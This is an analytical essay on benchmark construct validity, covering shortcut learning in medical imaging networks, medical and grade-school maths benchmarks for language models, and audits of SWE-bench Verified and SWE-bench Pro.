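When the rates were equal, the network did about equally well on both tests. The more the rates differed, the better it did on new patients from the same hospitals, but it did not improve in Indiana. The apparent decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. This is a clear construct failure, since the score rose by up to 0.16 without any sign that the network had become better at detecting pneumonia.

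The network scored 0.931 on patients it had never seen, so testing it on more patients from the same two hospitals would only have confirmed that score. Zech and colleagues therefore distinguish the problem from ordinary overfitting. Scoring each hospital separately exposes the problem, even without outside data.

The score of 0.931 was misleading, and the fall to 0.815 does not mean that the network worked worse in Indiana. It ranked patients there about as well as it ranked Mount Sinai's, and it scored higher there than the networks trained at a single hospital, although that advantage could be chance.

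### When the patients are different

A model's score can also fall at a new hospital even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on that hospital's patients and 0.717 on NIH's. It could not have learned which of the two hospitals had more pneumonia, because it had trained at only one. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older, and 46% of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 12% at NIH. Signs that separate the sick from the healthy in one group may work less well in the other.

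Testing on new patients from Mount Sinai could not have revealed this either, because they would have had the same mix of ages and illnesses as the old ones. The only remedy is to test the model on patients like those it will be used on.

A model's score can drop because it relied on a shortcut or because the patients changed, and the drop alone does not show which. Shortcuts were available even within Mount Sinai, where a network could distinguish ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%).

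*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) went further in separating the two causes. Early in the pandemic, several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The positive X-rays typically came from one collection and the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease.

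DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 COVID-positive X-rays, mostly taken from scientific papers and websites, and negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on new X-rays from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The drop remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This suggests that it did not arise just because published X-rays show clearer signs of disease than those of ordinary patients who test positive.

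They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which changed the networks' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. This is direct evidence of a shortcut, which a drop in score alone can't provide.

Testing a model on data from an outside hospital can miss some shortcuts, because they work there too. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in both the American and the Spanish data, so if more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, sex will help predict the disease in both. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a network meant to diagnose a collapsed lung might instead learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The network could score well at hospital after hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

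### Answering without the scan

Some medical benchmarks for language models pair each question with a scan or photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two such benchmarks, which are based on cases from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases.

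A correct answer without the picture can be legitimate, since a written case history can be enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the picture and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without the picture fell to exactly 20%, which suggests that the original wrong options had helped it guess the right one.

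GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions without the pictures, mainly because it often refused to answer. A doctor would probably prefer a refusal to a confident guess, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign that models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have repeated its old answers and got almost every question wrong, so GPT-5 was clearly using many of them. The new pictures may also have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

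The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*. They trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. New questions written in the same way would presumably not reveal the shortcut.

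Contamination is a different problem, because testing models on new questions would reveal it. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a benchmark raised models' accuracy, which is a sign of contamination. But contamination is unlikely to explain the ReXVQA result, because the model they started from was released a year before the benchmark.

They also report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six image and video benchmarks when the images were missing. These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with the image could keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

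### Exam questions and hospital records

The most common test of medical language models is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) checked whether MedQA scores predict performance on real patients. They matched each question to ten notes written by doctors at a large hospital, where the plan included the same diagnosis or drug, and tested seven models on both the questions and the notes.

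GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the records, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. Across the seven models tested, the correlation between the two scores is about zero, though Alaa and colleagues call it modest. When a model had answered a MedQA question correctly, it was right on the matching records only 29–56% of the time, depending on the model, which was 1 to 14 points above its average for all the records.

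Seven models are too few to establish that there is no relationship, and GPT-4's low score partly reflects how often it gave no answer on real notes. The two tests also differ in several ways at once, since MedQA lists the possible answers and describes cases with little irrelevant detail, and hospital notes do neither. New exam questions would share both features, so they could not show how models perform without them.

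Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, kept the multiple-choice format and changed the cases. Their benchmark, MR-Bench, uses 1,000 hospital admissions from a database of intensive care patients. For each admission, a model must pick the missing medications or the right procedures from eight options. GPT-5 scored highest, at 64.1%. Answers are marked against what the hospital did, so a reasonable alternative treatment may count as a mistake.

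Ren and colleagues also tested 13 small models that developers had adapted for medicine from general ones. Compared with the models they were built from, ten improved on both MedQA and the hospital records, and one got worse on both. The other two, MedGemma 4B and m1-7B, gained about 14 points on MedQA but lost 10 points and 1 point, respectively, on the hospital records. The paper's conclusion that gains on exams fail to carry over to real clinical tasks is therefore too strong. Across all 19 small models tested, including the general ones, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.57. MedQA scores therefore seem to predict fairly well which small model will do better on multiple-choice questions about real patients, but predict its accuracy on those questions poorly.

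Many researchers now accept that exams are not enough to evaluate medical models. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that exam-style questions test factual recall more than usefulness, and often cover a single moment instead of a course of care. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests models separately on guideline knowledge, standard scenarios, and scenarios built from real laboratory records.

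Open-ended questions avoid the multiple-choice format but are harder to score. HealthBench, for example, uses a language model to grade free-text answers against doctors' criteria. When Ren and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4.1 grade the same answers to 500 HealthBench questions, the full version gave an average score of 0.247 and the smaller one gave 0.420.

### Members of the public using chatbots

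A model could excel at both exams and records and still be little help to someone who feels ill at home. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults.

Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios, which described conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

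The trial had four arms, with 600 responses in each. Participants in three of them used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those in the control arm used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

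The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care.

In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they received the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The larger drop came between the models' replies and the participants' final answers, at most about a third of which included a relevant condition. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

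The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was right, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. They were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. Neither point explains why people with chatbots did worse than the control group, who had the same task and pay.

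Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. More questions would not have made the exam a better predictor, because no exam question requires the model to find out what is wrong from someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter. The ten scenarios were newly written, and the models identified the conditions almost perfectly when researchers typed the scenarios in.

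Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for people. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

### Trials in which models helped

The trial tested models from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken them. Better medical knowledge could improve advice on the level of care, where the trial's models alone were right only 56% of the time. It could do little for naming conditions, where the models alone already scored 95%, so any large improvement there would have to come from better conversations.

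Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, said that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The Star, 2026). OpenAI raised a related objection to a different study, of its ChatGPT Health service, saying that the service is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not single responses to a scenario (Advisory Board, 2026). This objection applies less to the Oxford trial, where participants could send as many messages as they liked.

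*SymptomAI* (2026) tested the remedy by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. The trial compared agents designed to ask follow-up questions with an ordinary chat that the user directs, and clinicians judged the agents' lists of possible diagnoses. This design can show whether better questions recover the details that users leave out, but not whether users then recognise the right diagnosis, which was the larger problem in the Oxford trial.

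People with medical training may be better at that step. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students probably knew more than the British public about which findings to report and which suggestions to believe, but the two trials also used different cases, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results is due to training. Training also doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

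## Grade-school mathematics tested with new and altered problems

School arithmetic lets researchers change one thing at a time, so a gap between scores is easier to explain than one between a medical exam and a real consultation, which differ in many ways. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. For several years GSM8K was a standard test of whether language models can reason through several steps, the construct it is meant to measure.

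### New problems written to match

GSM8K's test problems are public, so they can easily end up in a model's training data. To avoid this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test set, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write the problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a given number of steps, and the mix of steps followed GSM8K's. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team kept the 1,205 problems that best matched the size of GSM8K's answers. They did not publish the set, to keep it out of training data.

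The researchers also tested how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. This group is too small to rule out a difference in difficulty of a few points.

The table shows some of the results, all for models from 2024 or earlier that are now only of historical interest. Each prompt included worked examples, which came from GSM8K in the main experiment and from elsewhere in a second one. A negative drop means the model did better on GSM1k.

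| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
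| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Harder problems can't fully explain the drops, because Llama 2 70B lost less than a point despite starting from almost the same score as Phi-2. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain, because chance typically moves these differences by one or two points and several drops shrank with the second prompt.

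A model that has trained on the test problems should assign a high probability to their exact wording. Zhang and colleagues compared this probability with each model's drop in score. The rank correlation was 0.36, so memorisation probably explains some of the drops. However, Llemma's score hardly fell, even though it gave the wording a high probability and its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Math-Shepherd was also an exception, with one of the largest drops but a fairly low probability for the wording. Its training used a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these scores leaked GSM8K's chains of reasoning. Developers may also have kept whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K, which would be adaptive overfitting.

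The models with large drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the GSM1k problems, none of which it could have seen.

### What the best models' small drops show

At GPT-4o's level of accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about two points. So if the two sets are equally hard, fitting GSM8K's particular problems accounts for at most about two points of GPT-4o's 93%.

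That does not mean OpenAI kept the problems out of its training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. Memorising the answers also adds little to the score of a model that already solves nine problems in ten.

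Results on GSM1k, like those on any fresh test set, can show only that these models have not overfitted to individual test items, because a habit that suits GSM8K's style works on both sets. For example, if problems nearly always contain just the numbers needed for the answer, a model can do well without identifying which numbers matter.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks and adding conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions from each template, and also made versions with extra steps and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table gives results for nine of their 25 models, again as a historical record.

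| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Also two more useful clauses | Also an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
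| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models scored a few points lower when the names and numbers in the problems changed, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesise that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

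The statistical evidence for the smaller drops is thin. A score of 88 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes the 82.1% that Phi-3.5 mini scored on the new versions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025), a post in the ICLR Blogposts series, found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found most of the drops significant, but their test treats the score on the original 100 problems as exact, and they accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Those assumptions are a little too strict, because they ignore that each original problem has 50 close variants in the new set.

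Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, accounted for this pairing. They retested 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights, and found significant changes in eight.

The new numbers also tend to be larger. In the template printed by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the original problem involves 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. From separate tests of addition, Ivanova and colleagues estimate that arithmetic errors caused by the larger numbers would alone lower Phi-3.5 mini's score on this template by 4.5 points. Its score fell by 5.9 points across all 100 templates. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are larger across the dataset. When they adjusted for this, the effect stayed significant in four of the eight models.

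The causes seem to vary by model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the calculations itself, which suggests weak arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues found was patterns learned in training.

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the reasoning unchanged, so this part of GSM-Symbolic is mainly another check for item-level overfitting, although some of the arithmetic is also harder. In one respect it is a weaker check than GSM1k, because a model that had memorised the steps of a solution could apply them to all 50 versions of the problem, but not to one written from scratch.

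### Irrelevant clauses

The large drops came from adding irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Every model did significantly worse on these problems, even by Ivanova and colleagues' stricter test. The added length does not fully explain the drop, since o1-preview scored 94.0% on problems with two additional useful clauses and 77.4% on problems with an irrelevant one. When shown eight worked examples that contained irrelevant clauses, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

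However, a reader might reasonably assume that every clause in a problem matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether this assumption explains the lower scores, using GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Scores fell by about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One of the rejected clauses reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the 117 approved problems, the drops were between zero and two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for GPT-4o.

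So carelessly written distractors can produce a large drop by themselves. The post is weaker evidence about Apple's own problems, because a language model chose which clauses to keep and may have favoured clauses that language models easily ignore. In some of Apple's published examples, the clause plainly doesn't matter. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. Some of the failures in 2024 were therefore real mistakes, though nobody outside Apple can tell how many without the dataset.

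Whether these clauses test GSM8K's construct depends on how broadly one defines it. If the construct is working through the steps of a school exercise, guessing what the writer meant to be relevant is a different skill. If it is mathematical reasoning in general, it includes picking out the relevant facts, because problems outside school rarely come with only the necessary numbers.

On the broad definition, GSM8K was a poor measure of progress. From Mistral 7B to Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose by 45 points on the original problems but by 12 on those with an irrelevant clause. From GPT-4o mini to o1-preview, it rose by 1 point on the original problems and 23 on the altered ones. Any harder test would show some of this pattern, since weak models score near zero on it and strong ones still have room to improve. The ambiguous clauses also make the figures less reliable.

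### Practising the type of question

A model can also improve on GSM8K by training on thousands of other arithmetic word problems. This raises its population accuracy without copying any test items, so the gain carries over to GSM1k. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and do not regard it as cheating.

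Some developers add questions and answers to the general text that a model first learns from, and others choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and uses the ranking to filter the training data.

The usual checks for contamination look for reused test problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, checks 1,535 training tasks for copied passages, near-duplicates and close paraphrases of problems from GSM8K and other benchmarks. A new word problem of the same general type would pass these checks. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that outsiders have no access to the training data, so they usually can't run even these checks.

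Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of such practice on 56 base models, which are models that developers have not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention these methods. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

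A is accuracy, C is training computation, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 19 points on GSM8K and 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before each test, using about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K and about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer significant.

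The researchers also created the lead artificially by training older models on the mathematics problems. These models beat copies without that training by 22 points on GSM8K, and the lead vanished once both groups received the same further training.

Another experiment separates practising a format from memorising items. On ARC (a set of school-level questions) and HellaSwag, a model's answer is normally the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options as in MMLU and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by a wide margin on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so most of this lead probably came from practice with multiple choice.

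The correction also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average before the correction and 88% after it.

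### When practice is real learning

Practice helps models solve more arithmetic problems, just as it helps people. Someone who needs those problems solved should choose a model that has already had this training over one that might do equally well after it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that testing models as they are is still useful for judging whether they are ready for use.

The score misleads when people treat it as evidence of something broader, such as a better design or an ability to reason about unfamiliar tasks. The newer models' 19-point lead is weak evidence for either, since the older models caught up after fine-tuning that took very little computation compared with their original training. A lead is also weak evidence when two developers' models have had different amounts of practice. Such differences are likely, because developers have reasons to specialise in the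 tests that customers watch.

In the clearest case, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models led only in the multiple-choice format, so their lead is little evidence of better knowledge or common sense. If the scores are meant to measure those, the lead is a construct failure.

GSM8K is harder to judge because training on 600,000 problems could teach an older model some mathematics as well as familiarise it with the format. Equal scores after this training therefore do not prove that the models were equally able before it.

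*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses a correction that teaches models much less. Each model first trains on one problem with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, receiving a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often over repeated attempts. This mostly strengthens what the model can already do. In one check, training on half of a benchmark's questions also improved performance on the other half.

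They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead nearly vanished after the correction. Most of the fine-tuning had apparently brought out abilities that the base model already had. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage, so its extra training probably taught it to reason better.

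When a correction uses outside training data, the resulting ranking partly reflects the choice of that data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on four collections of reasoning problems, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

### Current models and competition problems

By 2026 the leading models scored near the maximum on grade-school arithmetic, so scores on GSM8K and its variants no longer distinguish them. The GSM1k paper anticipated this and promised that its problems would be published by June 2025.

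Competitions are a natural replacement because they use new problems every year. Wang and Heckel's tests include the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5-Math, so the base model can't have memorised them. On average over the AIME papers and two other benchmarks, it still trailed most of its fine-tuned versions before the correction and came close to them afterwards. New competition problems therefore prevent older models from relying on memorised answers, but they don't remove the advantage of having practised that kind of problem. Each year's AIME also has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

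## SWE-bench and the merging of AI-written code

Programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, so SWE-bench, the best-known software engineering benchmark, checks a model's code by running tests on it instead of comparing it with a reference answer. This adds a source of error, because the tests can reject good fixes or accept bad ones.

### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

Many software projects host their code on GitHub, where users open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. A developer then proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and came with tests, and discarded any that would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

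A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. Some of the tests come from the original pull request, and fail on the old code but pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes all the tests.

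The original developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The test requires the function to issue a warning with the exact wording developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a nearly impossible task.

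### Choosing the 500 Verified problems

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers and 93 Python developers, who screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task on how clearly the issue described the problem and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, taking as many as possible of those that would take longest to solve and the rest at random. Even so, fewer than a tenth of the 500 would take an experienced developer more than an hour.

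GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Verified contains more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original scores had understated the model's ability partly because of unfair tests. The screening was much less thorough in checking for tests that were too lenient. Developers could mention in a comment that a test was easy to pass without solving the problem, but they did not rate every task for this.

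### OpenAI's audit of the hardest problems

By February 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found material flaws in 59.4%, of three kinds:

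- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** demand a particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for things the issue does not ask for. One pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
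- **Other flaws (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

These problems were chosen from those that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports it as one. The audit found flaws in 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. If a model with no knowledge of the original fixes could solve none of these 82, it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

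### Memorised fixes

The second reason for abandoning Verified was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a rule for checking usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened. GPT-5 also had access to the original fix during the questioning, although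 another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

OpenAI's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. But OpenAI does not report how many of them earlier models had also solved, or how many GPT-5.2 solved by a good guess. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better, which gives OpenAI a possible competitive reason to retire it.

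Contamination and narrow tests require different checks. Contamination affects particular items, so new issues would expose it, as new arithmetic problems did for GSM8K. New issues collected in the same way would not expose narrow tests, because their tests would also be written for a single fix. The two faults can also reinforce each other, since memorising a fix helps most when the tests are narrow. A model that remembers the pylint fix can name its function `get_annotation`, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail the tests.

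### Which way faulty tests move a score

Tests that reject correct work lower scores, and tests that accept faulty work raise them. Let v be the share of tasks for which a model writes a valid patch, a the share of valid patches that the tests reject, and b the share of invalid patches that they accept. Then:

score = v(1 − a) + (1 − v)b

Suppose the tests reject 20% of valid patches and accept 30% of invalid ones. These are invented rates, but they show what happens to models of different ability:

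| Valid patches | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |

The score is too high for the weakest model, too low for the strongest, and happens to be correct for the one in between. From the weakest model to the strongest, the share of valid patches rises by 70 points, but the score rises by only 35. As long as the two error rates are the same for every model, faulty tests make real progress look smaller but do not create false progress.

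The score can rise without any improvement in skill only if the error rates change. Models can lower a by memorising the names that narrow tests require, or raise b by learning to pass weak tests without fixing the problem.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to guard against both contamination and unfair tests. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks:

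| Set | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects |
| Held out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups |

The open-source projects' licences generally require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects. They kept the held-out set private so they could later check for overfitting to the public set.

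The tasks are also larger, with original fixes averaging 107 lines across four files. To keep narrow tests from rejecting valid solutions, people wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, specified the names the tests use. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, a drop that Deng and colleagues attribute to such rejections.

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had questioned models and found far fewer memorised fixes for Pro than for Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete Pro fix. But scores on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

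Part of this rise comes from how people ran the models. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at a medium reasoning setting when Deng and colleagues limited runs to 50 turns and $2 per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits. With up to 250 turns and no cost limit, it scored 42.7%, according to the results page for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The best model in the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 44%. Measured from that score, the rise is about 36 points instead of 57. Groups that compare models can avoid this problem by using the same setup for all of them, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

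### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's public set. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task. The researcher and agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

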